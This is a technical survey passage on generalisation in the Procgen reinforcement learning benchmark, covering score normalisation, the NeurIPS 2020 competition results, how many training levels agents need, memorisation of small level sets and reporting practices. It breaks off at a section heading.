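Some researchers still use the hard levels. CleanRL, a project that publishes simple implementations of reinforcement learning algorithms, tested PPO and a related algorithm on hard levels to match the original papers, but trained them for 100 million steps, half the recommended number. The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, a modified version of Procgen, describes 500 training levels as typical, which is the number for hard difficulty.

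Researchers often cannot compare their methods directly because they use different settings. *Local Feature Swapping* introduces CLOP, a method that swaps neighbouring features inside the network during training. The paper could not compare CLOP with its closest competitor, IDAAC, on hard levels because IDAAC had no published results on them. It instead compared CLOP with mixreg, an earlier method that trains the agent on blends of images. CLOP did better in 10 of the 16 games after 200 million steps on hard levels.

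CLOP outperformed PPO in most games on hard levels, as it had on easy ones. This is some evidence that a method that works well on easy levels can also work well on hard ones. But the agents trained separately on each difficulty, so the result doesn't show that an agent trained on easy levels can play hard ones.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), unusually, mixes the two difficulties. Its agents train for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, 100 easy and 100 hard. At regular intervals the agent plays each level once, and the paper reports the average return. The paper can report separate averages for easy and hard levels, but the agent has trained on all of them, so the scores measure how well it learned those levels and don't show how it would play new ones of either difficulty.

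### From easy levels to hard ones

To test transfer from easy to hard levels, a researcher would train an agent only on easy levels and measure its return on hard ones without further training. None of the protocols above does this, so a good result on unseen easy levels is no evidence that the agent can cope with larger mazes or more enemies than it met in training.

To settle the question, the researcher would need to report results for each maze size separately, because the average return on hard levels would not be enough. An agent that solved every maze up to 15 cells wide and failed in every larger one would still solve about 57 per cent of hard mazes and average 5.7 points out of 10. This could look like partial transfer, even though the agent could not solve mazes larger than those it trained on.

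The researcher would also have to train a second agent on hard levels for comparison, as Farebrother and colleagues did for new Atari modes.

The closest evidence comes from within easy mode, where Tan and colleagues removed groups of settings from training and then tested the agents on the full range. In many cases the agents still did well on the settings left out of training, but in some games removing certain settings stopped them from learning.

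The US Army Research Lab built its version of Procgen for tests of this kind. Its developers argue that methods which help on new levels from the same distribution often fail after even a small change to that distribution. Researchers can withhold some of the backgrounds, player images, enemy images or platform difficulties during training, then include them in the test. Where the options have a natural order, researchers can withhold either the highest values or some in the middle. CoinRun supports all four types of variation, BigFish supports only backgrounds and enemies, and Chaser and Plunder support none. The lab released the program before publishing any results from it.

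## How a Procgen score is calculated and compared

A return of 8 means very different things in different Procgen games. In CoinRun the agent has finished 80 per cent of its levels, while in BigFish, where the maximum is 40, it has played poorly. To combine the games into one score, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each game's return with two constants:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_norm is the normalised return, R is the agent's mean return, R_min is roughly what an agent can score without seeing the screen, and R_max is roughly the highest score possible in practice. A benchmark score is usually the mean of the 16 normalised returns. Cobbe and colleagues preferred the mean to the median because they had designed the games to be similarly difficult and saw no need to guard against outliers.

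### The two constants for each game

Cobbe and colleagues found R_min by training an agent with the image masked out. This agent can't react to anything in the game, but it can still learn which actions tend to lead to reward.

They found R_max in several ways. In 11 games it follows directly from the rules, as in Maze, where the only reward is 10. In CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber the available reward varies between levels, so they generated many levels and averaged the highest return possible in each. StarPilot and FruitBot have a theoretical limit that is easy to work out but is a poor guide to what a good player can achieve, so for these two games they used PPO's score after 8 billion steps, 40 times the usual number, with batches eight times the normal size. They watched the trained agents play and judged them very close to optimal.

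| Game | Easy R_min | Easy R_max | Hard R_min | Hard R_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| BossFight | 0.5 | 13 | 0.5 | 13 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.5 | 12 | 2 | 13.4 |
| Chaser | 0.5 | 13 | 0.5 | 14.2 |
| Climber | 2 | 12.6 | 1 | 12.6 |
| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 19 | 1.5 | 19 |
| FruitBot | −1.5 | 32.4 | −0.5 | 27.2 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Jumper | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
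| Leaper | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Maze | 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 13 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Ninja | 3.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 64 | 1.5 | 35 |

The normalisation constants depend on the difficulty. Suppose an agent averages 17 points in StarPilot. On hard levels its normalised return is (17 − 1.5) / (35 − 1.5) = 0.46. On easy levels it is (17 − 2.5) / (64 − 2.5) = 0.24. Applying the hard constants to the easy result would nearly double the score.

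CoinRun's minimum is 5 out of 10 because the blind agent reaches the coin in about half of the levels. The coin is always at the far right, so the agent presumably learned to keep running and jumping that way. An agent that reaches the coin in 75 per cent of levels has a normalised return of 0.5, because it is halfway between the blind agent and a perfect one.

Random play can produce a normalised return below 0. Keshari tested an agent on easy levels, with each of the 15 actions equally likely to be chosen. In CoinRun it averaged 3.28 points, a normalised return of −0.34. In the other seven games tested, its normalised return was between −0.06 and 0.

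A score of 1 can also be impossible to achieve. Jumper's defective levels limit even a perfect player to a normalised return of about 0.9.

### Test return, generalisation gap and sample efficiency

Researchers can normalise an agent's test return (its mean return on unseen levels), its generalisation gap and its sample-efficiency score, but each answers a different question. The gap is the easiest to misread, because an agent that has learned nothing has no gap. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the gap in some games is small only because the agent plays badly on both sets of levels. Keshari's results for PPO, trained on 200 easy levels, include several examples:

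| Game | Training steps | Training return | Test return | Gap | Normalised gap | Normalised test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8 million | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BossFight | 8 million | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 0.61 | −0.08 |

CoinRun has almost no gap, but its agents are only a little better than a blind one. FruitBot has the largest raw gap of the four and by far the best play on unseen levels. Its gap looks larger than it is because its scores have a wide range. The gap between two normalised scores is the raw gap divided by R_max − R_min, since the R_min subtracted from each score cancels out. After normalisation, Heist's gap is more than three times as large as FruitBot's.

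A change in the gap can be just as misleading. In Heist, Keshari's agents had a gap of 1.54 after 8 million steps and 3.94 after 25 million. Their test return rose only from 2.88 to 3.00, still below the 3.15 that random play scored on the same levels. The gap grew because the agents got better at the training levels, although the longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel. A method can also shrink the gap just by making an agent worse at its training levels. Test return is the better measure of how well an agent will play a new level, and the gap helps explain why that return is low.

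### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

The 2020 competition scored both sample efficiency and generalisation. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, 545 people from 44 countries registered, and the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions. Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents, so the organisers could train every submission from scratch, including on four new games that no entrant had seen: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone.

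The warm-up round used only CoinRun. The first round added BigFish, Miner and the hidden game Caterpillar, which counted for half the score. The second round used six public games and all four hidden ones, and each group again counted for half the score. Entrants in that round could train on only 200 levels per game.

The ten best teams reached the final, which used all 20 games and had two tracks. Agents trained on all levels in the sample-efficiency track and on 200 levels in the generalisation track. In both tracks, they trained on each game for up to 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor, and were then tested on 1,000 random levels. The hidden games discouraged entrants from tuning their programs to the public ones, but counted for only a fifth of the score in the final.

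| Team | Base algorithm | Generalisation score (rank) | Sample-efficiency score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.608 (1) | 0.768 (1) |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 (2) | 0.670 (7) |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.490 (5) | 0.723 (3) |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 (8) | 0.734 (2) |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

TRI won both tracks with Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), an extension of PPO that partly separates the training of the policy and the value function. The team shifted images by random amounts during part of the training, penalised the agent for doing nothing and rescaled the rewards. It reported that the rescaling had a significant effect.

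MSRL came second in generalisation with ordinary PPO. It tuned every setting, including the size of the network, and added a penalty on large weights. Its score was more than two and a half times that of the organisers' PPO, so when a new algorithm beats an untuned PPO, much of its lead may come from tuning. The entrant ttom, who also used PPO, got the biggest single improvement from doubling the width of the network's layers.

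Schapke entered a modified version of P3O that learned only from stored earlier play. It came second in sample efficiency but eighth in generalisation, so learning quickly from unlimited levels did not guarantee good play after training on 200 levels. Some methods that work elsewhere failed here. Networks with a memory trained too slowly, and extra prediction tasks made performance worse, possibly because they used too much of the two hours.

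The organisers ran each finalist three times per track and counted only the best result. If a method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above its mean. The rule therefore favours methods whose scores vary more between runs, and it makes the counted scores higher than those of a typical run.

### Dreamer, PPG and PPO on hard levels

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) compares PPO and PPG with the third version of Dreamer, which trains its policy inside a learned world model. The agents trained for 50 million steps on all hard levels, so the comparison tests sample efficiency. The table gives raw returns for seven games and the normalised mean, in per cent, for all 16. OpenAI's PPO and PPG scores come from earlier work.

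| Game | Dreamer | PPG | Hafner and colleagues' PPO | OpenAI's PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.62 | 31.26 | 12.72 | 10.92 |
| FruitBot | 11.04 | 24.32 | 21.69 | 20.28 |
| Heist | 8.51 | 3.77 | 6.87 | 2.25 |
| Jumper | 9.17 | 5.84 | 6.13 | 5.09 |
| Maze | 6.85 | 7.06 | 7.86 | 4.97 |
| Miner | 5.71 | 9.08 | 12.97 | 7.56 |
| Plunder | 23.81 | 13.44 | 3.99 | 11.16 |
| Normalised mean, all games | 66.0 | 64.9 | 42.8 | 41.2 |

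Dreamer and PPG have nearly the same mean but are good at different games. PPG scores more than three times as much as Dreamer in BigFish but less than half as much in Heist. Dreamer is ahead in nine games and PPG in seven. Leaving out one game can change which one leads. Without Heist, PPG would lead by 68 to 65, and without BigFish, Dreamer would lead by 69 to 64.

The two versions of PPO also have similar means, even though one scores three times as much in Heist and the other nearly three times as much in Plunder. Some of this variation could be luck, because Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer and their own PPO only once per game, citing the amount of computing required. Each Dreamer run took about 16 days on one A100 GPU, so running all 16 games once took around 258 GPU-days.

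Readers can also check the constants against the normalised means. Some text versions of the original table give FruitBot's hard-mode minimum as 5, but that would make Dreamer's mean 65.1 instead of the 66.0 obtained with −0.5.

### Recent results on 200 easy levels

Most recent work on generalisation uses 200 easy levels and 25 million steps. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024), Jesson and Jiang followed this protocol with VSOP, an algorithm that explores by randomly switching off parts of the policy network. They gave the network the last 16 frames instead of one, replaced its filters with ones that also extend across time, and doubled their number. The mean normalised test return over five runs per game rose from 0.42 to 0.64. A smaller version of these changes did not help PPO in the same way and made it worse in some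 games.

The standard Procgen network, called IMPALA after the system that introduced it, passes the features at every position in its final grid to the next layer. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) instead averaged each feature over the whole image, which improved generalisation most in games where the view does not follow the player.

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, then rendered the games at up to 112 by 112 pixels, without showing any more of the level. At the highest resolution, the widest Impoola network reached a test score of 0.674, compared with 0.527 for the best IMPALA network, which did best at 80 by 80. The gains were largest in games where small or distant objects matter, such as StarPilot and Dodgeball. In most set-ups, the agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels, still considerably higher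 than their test scores. Training on the larger images took about 2.7 times as long.

The following table puts these results beside the earlier ones, with the settings needed to interpret them:

| Method | Difficulty | Training levels | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI's PPG, 2020 | Easy | 200 | 8 million | 0.608 (mean, 20 games) |
| TRI's PPG, 2020 | Easy | All | 8 million | 0.768 (mean, 20 games) |
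| Dreamer, 2023 | Hard | All | 50 million | 0.660 (mean) |
| Enlarged VSOP, 2024 | Easy | 200 | 25 million | 0.64 (mean), 0.70 (interquartile mean) |
| Impoola at 112 × 112 pixels, 2026 | Easy | 200 | 25 million | 0.674 (interquartile mean) |

The last two rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because the difficulty, number of levels, number of steps and type of average all match. However, one network received 16 frames and the other received a single, sharper frame, and the researchers measured the scores differently. A difference of less than 0.03 is too small to show that enlarged VSOP is better.

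### Why other published scores are hard to compare

The type of average alone can change a score considerably. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so with five runs of each of the 16 games, it averages the middle 40 of 80 scores. For the same enlarged VSOP runs, Jesson and Jiang report a mean of 0.64, an interquartile mean of 0.70 and a median of 0.75. They also report an "optimality gap" of 0.36, which is the average shortfall from a score of 1 and is unrelated to the generalisation gap.

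The word "normalised" can also refer to a different scale. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* divides its returns by the average return of its own baseline, so the baseline scores 100 per cent. Its best method scores 124 per cent, which means that the agent did 24 per cent better than the baseline on levels both had trained on, not that it exceeded the practical maximum.

Some papers use only part of the benchmark. *Imagined Autocurricula* uses five games, chosen partly because earlier agents trained on recorded play had done badly in them. An average over those five games can't be compared with an average over all 16.

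Agents labelled "PPO" can use different networks, which affects their scores. CleanRL's *Procgen and Learning to Generalize in RL* presents results from an older and smaller network than IMPALA, and its StarPilot runs improved a great deal after a switch to IMPALA. Cobbe and colleagues found that the same type of small network almost completely failed to learn on hard levels. Settings can also be unclear within a single paper, as when Trumpp and colleagues give the number of hard training levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another.

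Researchers also have to decide whether a trained agent being tested draws each action at random according to the policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely one. With the same trained Miner agents, Keshari got a test return of 5.93 by drawing actions at random and 0.60 by taking the most likely one, which is below the 1.17 scored by random play. In FruitBot, taking the most likely action worked better, so there is no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other.

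One possible explanation is that an agent that always takes the most likely action can repeat the same mistake forever. The Gamma team saw this in the competition, where its agent got stuck whenever a wrong move left the situation unchanged. The team kept choosing actions at random but gave extra weight to the more probable ones, and its scores improved in every game.

Keshari examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen projects, 11 of which tested agents on unseen levels. All 11 sampled actions from the policy when testing PPO-type agents, but in nine the test code did not set this explicitly. Six of these 11 reported a running average over test episodes collected during training, so their scores mixed several versions of the agent. The code for enlarged VSOP is one of these six. Trumpp and colleagues instead tested on 2,500 episodes, each with a new level.

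### How many runs and episodes a score needs

Even with identical settings, a score depends partly on which test levels come up. In CoinRun every episode earns 0 or 10, so if an agent succeeds half the time, the standard deviation of its return is 5. The standard error of a mean over n episodes is then 5/√n, or 0.5 points for 100 episodes and 0.1 for 2,500. One unit on CoinRun's normalised scale equals 5 points, so these errors become 0.1 and 0.02. A 100-episode test therefore can't reliably distinguish normalised scores of 0.6 and 0.7.

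More episodes give a better estimate of a trained agent's performance, but several training runs are needed to measure how much the result would change if the researcher trained it again. Papers usually call these runs "seeds". Such a seed controls the network's starting weights and the agent's random choices, and is unrelated to the seeds that generate levels.

In Keshari's summary, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) favour reporting the interquartile mean with a bootstrap interval when there are few runs. To calculate the interval, a researcher repeatedly draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, separately for each game, and recalculates the score. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of these scores, and it shows how much the result depends on the particular runs. Trumpp and colleagues report their results this way, with five runs per game.

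If the runs of each game give similar results, the interquartile mean mostly leaves out the four worst and four best Procgen games. This is a disadvantage because an agent can then fail completely in a few games with little effect on its score. The ordinary mean counts those failures but is more sensitive to an extreme score in a single game. Reporting both means, along with the score for each game, avoids having to choose between them.

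Claims about individual games need more care because Procgen has 16 games. If a new method is no different from the old one, testing each game at the usual 5 per cent threshold will still show a difference in at least one game about 56 per cent of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Keshari used a stricter threshold across the eight games to correct for this. After the correction, six runs were too few to show that PPO beat random play in BigFish, even though all six scored above it.

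Repeating a test with different levels can also change the conclusion. Keshari compared two networks in Heist on three random selections of levels. The p-value for the difference in test return (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance alone) ranged from 0.028, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, to 0.27, which is above it.

Keshari recommends that researchers test one fixed version of the agent, state how it chooses actions, and fix the random selection of test levels so that others can repeat it. They should choose their statistical tests before seeing the results. They should also measure random play on both the training and test levels. This takes only minutes and would reveal cases like Heist, where an agent with a large gap between training and test scores plays new levels no better than chance.

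## How many training levels an agent needs

In Heist, agents trained on 200 levels can learn to play those levels fairly well but still play new ones no better than chance. The simplest remedy is to train on more levels. Agents often need thousands, and the number varies with the game, the network and the length of training.

### The CoinRun experiment

In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in their number of training levels. Eight had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level in every episode. All nine trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The team then measured how often each agent reached the coin, using 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on unseen ones. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets.

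The table gives the percentage of levels solved by each of two networks. Nature-CNN, the small network that DQN used for Atari, has three convolutional layers, and IMPALA has 15 layers.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
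| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solve nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. This is poor, since a blind agent reaches the coin in about half the levels of Procgen's CoinRun. IMPALA's gap between training and new levels is still 19 points with 500 training levels, but falls below 2 points with 4,000 and almost disappears with 16,000.

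Nature-CNN also has a gap of less than 2 points at 16,000 levels, but partly because it does worse on the training levels. Between the smallest and largest sets, its success on training levels falls by 10 points, while its success on unseen levels rises by 21. It solves fewer unseen levels with 16,000 training levels than IMPALA does with 2,000.

Agents with larger sets of training levels did not get more practice. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them, so its episodes lasted about 128 steps on average. At that episode length, an agent with 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels plays each one about 125 times. The agent with 16,000 levels does better on new levels because its experience is more varied.

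Other games can need many more levels. Cobbe and colleagues ran the same test on RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and uses a network with memory. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2 per cent of them and 87.5 per cent of new ones. It took 64,000 training mazes to narrow the gap to about 1 percentage point.

### From 100 to 100,000 levels in Procgen

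In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues extended the experiment to all 16 games. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 hard levels for 200 million steps, with four runs for each setting. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

Agents trained on 10,000 levels would often have little gap between training and test performance. The standard sets of 200 easy or 500 hard levels are far smaller, so a gap is normal and doesn't mean that something is wrong with the algorithm. The small sets are useful for comparing methods because they leave a gap to reduce.

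The number of levels needed also depends on how long the agent trains, and a set that seems large enough early in training can turn out to be too small later. After 8 million steps on 200 easy levels of StarPilot, Keshari's agents had no measurable generalisation gap. After 25 million steps, the gap was 2.11 points, although the return on unseen levels had risen from about 18 to 28. The longer runs used more copies of the game in parallel, so training time may not be the only cause.

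### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on the same sequence of levels in every episode. Each episode started on the first level, and the agent moved to the next level whenever it finished one. If it failed, the episode ended. This is roughly how agents train on an Atari game. The team used easy levels, but the agents still rarely got past the 20th level in any game.

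The agents learned almost nothing that helped them when the team tested them on random sequences of levels from the same generator. In most games, they had become competent at the first several levels during training, and their training scores had suggested steady progress.

A program generated the levels in both sequences, so procedural generation alone doesn't produce general skill. It can help by supplying a great many different levels, but only if the agent trains on them.

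The experiment can't separate the effect of having few levels from the effect of their fixed order. An agent that keeps failing on the fifth level replays the first four and never sees the sixth. But 20 levels is a fifth of the smallest set in the main experiment, where agents already overfitted strongly, so having few levels could explain much of the failure.

### How agents exploit a small set

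The same actions always have the same result in a given Procgen level, so an agent that recognises the level can reuse whatever worked there before. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to speed-running, in which a player who knows a level by heart finishes it as fast as possible. The agent can take a running jump without seeing where it will land, because it has learned that nothing dangerous is there, but the same jump may be fatal on a new level.

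Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy which identifies the level can score higher on a finite training set than one which responds only to the state of the game. Training to maximise return on those levels therefore rewards memorisation, even if the agent explores them thoroughly. They also give an upper limit on the expected gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible values. I is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, which measures how much the policy depends on those particular levels. If D and I stay the same, using four times as many levels halves the limit on the gap. The actual gap can be much smaller than the limit, so a researcher can't work out from the formula how many levels to use.

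Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on CoinRun, where the maximum return is 10. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on them and 7.47 on unseen levels. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on those 500 levels and 9.05 on unseen ones. The more general agent scored lower on the 500 levels, which is consistent with the proof. It also took almost five steps longer on average to reach the coin there, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps, though the difference varied widely between levels.

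The paper also tested two ways to get more out of the same 500 levels. Penalising large weights and covering random parts of the image raised the return on unseen levels to 7.99. The paper's own method, which divides the levels into groups and trains a policy for each, reached 8.23. The agent acts on the average of all the policies, so a trick that works in only one group has less influence. Both results were well below the 9.05 achieved by the agent with unlimited levels.

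Ordinary Procgen agents also seem able to tell their training levels apart. *DRED* trained PPO on 200 easy levels of each game, then used a simple classifier to guess the current level from the agent's internal features. The classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. Across games and methods of choosing levels, the amount of information about the level correlated at 0.6 with the generalisation gap. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, because a network can contain information that its policy does not use.

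### Why training scores can rise with more levels

An image classifier's score on its training examples usually falls as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. In many Procgen games, an agent's training score starts to rise again once there are enough training levels. The CoinRun paper gives exact figures for a related game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which the agent explores a larger level to find several coins. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The agents trained for 2 billion steps.

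| Training levels | Training return | Return on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

With 100 training levels, the agent can apparently memorise a good route through most of them. With 1,600, it may have too many levels to memorise but too few to learn to play well in general. Beyond that point, skills learned on some training levels help on others, so training and test scores both rise.

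Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered from easy to hard. The levels here are not ordered, but they vary in difficulty, so the agent can succeed on the easy ones first and use what it learns to tackle harder ones. The original CoinRun generator deliberately varies difficulty by giving each level a value from 1 to 3, with equal probability. This value affects the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

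Easy levels matter most when the agent is unlikely to find a reward by chance. This was the case on the single hard levels of the exploration mode, where PPO's average return was 0.

### Watching the curriculum with C-Procgen

To observe this process, Tan and colleagues used C-Procgen, which exposes more than 100 of the parameters behind the seed. They trained PPO agents for 25 million steps on all easy levels of nine games, with five runs per game and no imposed order of levels. They recorded results separately for each combination of parameters, such as a maze's size and number of keys. The results included the agent's score, the number of steps it spent on that combination and the average loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

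In Ninja, agents first did well on levels with few sections and small gaps, and did well on the longest levels with the widest gaps only towards the end of training. The loss was highest on levels that were of medium difficulty for the agent at the time, so the peak moved from easier to harder levels as the agent improved. When an agent always wins or always fails a level, it can predict the result accurately and has little error to correct. The other games showed a similar pattern.

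This finding is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues call levels easy when agents score well on them early. The order does match features that should make levels easier, such as smaller gaps. But changing which levels agents train on gives stronger evidence that they need the easier ones.

The team divided each game's parameter combinations into three groups by loss and left out one group at a time. In CoinRun, Heist and Ninja, leaving out one group stalled learning. In Climber, CoinRun and Heist, leaving out a different group improved the overall score, perhaps because those levels were too difficult for the agent to learn much from. More variety therefore does not always improve results when the amount of training is fixed.

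A further experiment added levels to Leaper, where each increase in difficulty within easy mode adds both a road lane and a water lane. After 25 million training steps on the original levels, the agent's loss was still not concentrated on the hardest ones. When six intermediate combinations of road and water lanes were added, the hardest levels began to account for more of the loss after about 2 million steps. Allowing all 16 combinations also sped up learning, but by less. The extra levels seem to help the agent progress to harder ones, although the experiment covers only one game.

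C-Procgen also showed that the agent learns little from much of its training. In the middle of training, hard levels took up most of the steps, while the loss was concentrated on easier ones. Tan and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing the average loss per step with the loss per step on the type of level where it is highest. Suppose 80 per cent of steps come from hard levels with a loss of 0.1, and the rest from medium levels with a loss of 1. The average loss is then 0.28, which is 28 per cent of the loss on medium levels alone.

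### Choosing levels instead of adding them

A researcher with a fixed set of training levels can try to use it better by choosing which level the agent plays next. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) scores each level by how wrong the agent's value predictions were when it last played that level. Levels with larger errors come up more often. Because the scores go out of date as the agent improves, the method also gives some preference to levels the agent has not played recently.

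When agents trained on the standard 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, Prioritized Level Replay significantly improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games. Jiang and colleagues then combined it with an earlier method that automatically picks ways to alter the training images, and together the two raised the test return by more than 76 per cent relative to ordinary PPO. Tan and colleagues found that the games with the greatest mismatch between practice and loss tended to benefit most from Prioritized Level Replay, but they compared only eight games.

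Prioritized Level Replay may also work by making memorisation harder. *DRED* argues that an agent can predict value perfectly on every training level only if it can tell the levels apart, so a very small prediction error is a warning sign of memorisation. Prioritized Level Replay chooses levels with small errors less often. When *DRED* used it, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the level fell from 49 to 35 per cent and the generalisation gap shrank, but the test return did not improve in 3 of the 16 games.

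*DRED* also tried choosing the levels that were hardest to identify. Identification accuracy fell to 19 per cent and the generalisation gap was the smallest of any method, but test scores were the worst because the agents learned less during training.

### Larger and better networks

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks did better on unseen levels after training on 500, although they might be expected to memorise a small set more easily. They tested IMPALA at its normal width and with two and four times as many filters in each layer, which gives it about 4 and 16 times as many parameters. The wider networks also learned faster on unlimited hard levels. The improvements were fairly consistent, though some games benefited more than others.

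Nature-CNN learned almost nothing, whether it trained on 500 hard levels or on all of them. The same design can learn some generated games, since it solved about 90 per cent of new CoinRun levels after training on unlimited ones. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that small networks struggle with Procgen's variety. A researcher who used only this network could easily mistake its failure for a weakness of the training algorithm.

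A network's architecture matters as well as its size. In their 2025 paper on Impoola, Trumpp and colleagues showed that a double-width IMPALA network has 1.44 million parameters, 73 per cent of them in a single layer after the filters. An Impoola network of the same width has 0.41 million. The largest Impoola network they tested scored 17 per cent higher than IMPALA on unseen levels, with 35 per cent fewer parameters.

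Trumpp and colleagues' 2026 work on image resolution suggests that part of the gap comes from how much detail the agent can see. With the same 200 training levels, the gap for the widest Impoola network narrowed from about 0.3 at 48 by 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 by 112. Higher resolution helped less when agents trained on all levels. Sharper images may therefore make up for some of the missing variety, but agents still need more levels.

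### Training and test levels from the same distribution

All these curves measure performance on new levels from the generator that made the training levels. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this limits what researchers can learn from benchmarks like Procgen. Because one seed controls everything, researchers can meaningfully choose only the size of the training set.

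Kirk and colleagues distinguish between interpolation, where test values fall within the range seen in training, and extrapolation, where they fall outside it. An agent trained on mazes 3 to 15 cells wide interpolates when it plays a new maze 10 cells wide and extrapolates when it plays one 20 cells wide. In an intermediate case, every value appeared in training but the combination is new.

Procgen's standard test mostly measures interpolation, because the training and test levels come from the same ranges. The test may include some new combinations by chance. Easy FruitBot, for example, has 100 combinations of the number of fruits and the number of other objects. If they are equally likely, a training set of 200 levels will miss about 13 of them. The original program does not report which combinations are missing, so a researcher can't score them separately.

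The same problem makes failures hard to explain. A CoinRun agent may meet a new background, an unusual arrangement of platforms and more enemies in the same test level. If it dies, its return is 0 whatever the cause. To find out which feature was responsible, researchers have to label the generated levels or change the program to vary one feature at a time. C-Procgen and the US Army Research Lab's version let researchers vary many of the features individually.

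Training on more levels from the same generator may not prepare an agent for a different kind of task. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that spreading 20,000 programming problems over four types of task, instead of one, improved language models' results on mathematics tests outside the training domain. Procgen's standard curves can't show this effect because they add levels without adding new kinds of task.

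Kirk and colleagues still support using procedural generation, which they say is often the only good way to get enough variety. They also say that testing on held-out seeds should be standard throughout reinforcement learning, even in work that isn't about generalisation. For future benchmarks, they recommend combining generated content with features that researchers can control. One of their examples is Obstacle Tower, a 3D game that generates its floor layouts but lets researchers set the visual features.

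One advantage of drawing training and test levels from the same distribution is that harder test levels can't explain a large gap between training and test scores. Even this easier test is far from solved, since agents still score much lower on new levels than on familiar ones. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard agents to cope with values entirely outside their training range, so a benchmark made up only of such tests might show little difference between methods.

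## What visual variety does to what agents learn

A new Procgen level has new artwork as well as a new layout, so an agent may fail because the level looks different, even if the task is no harder. Varied artwork makes learning harder, because the network has to pick out coins and enemies against many backgrounds instead of one. But it also breaks accidental links between appearance and success, because a detail that appeared alongside reward on one background is often missing on the next.

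The added difficulty may partly explain why Cobbe and colleagues' smallest network failed on hard levels. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) used photographs to show the benefit of variety. They trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Its accuracy fell from 95 to 40 per cent, so it had probably learned to sort the animals largely by brightness. When Lee and colleagues randomly changed the colours and textures of the training images, accuracy on the test images rose to 84 per cent.

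### How artwork can identify a level

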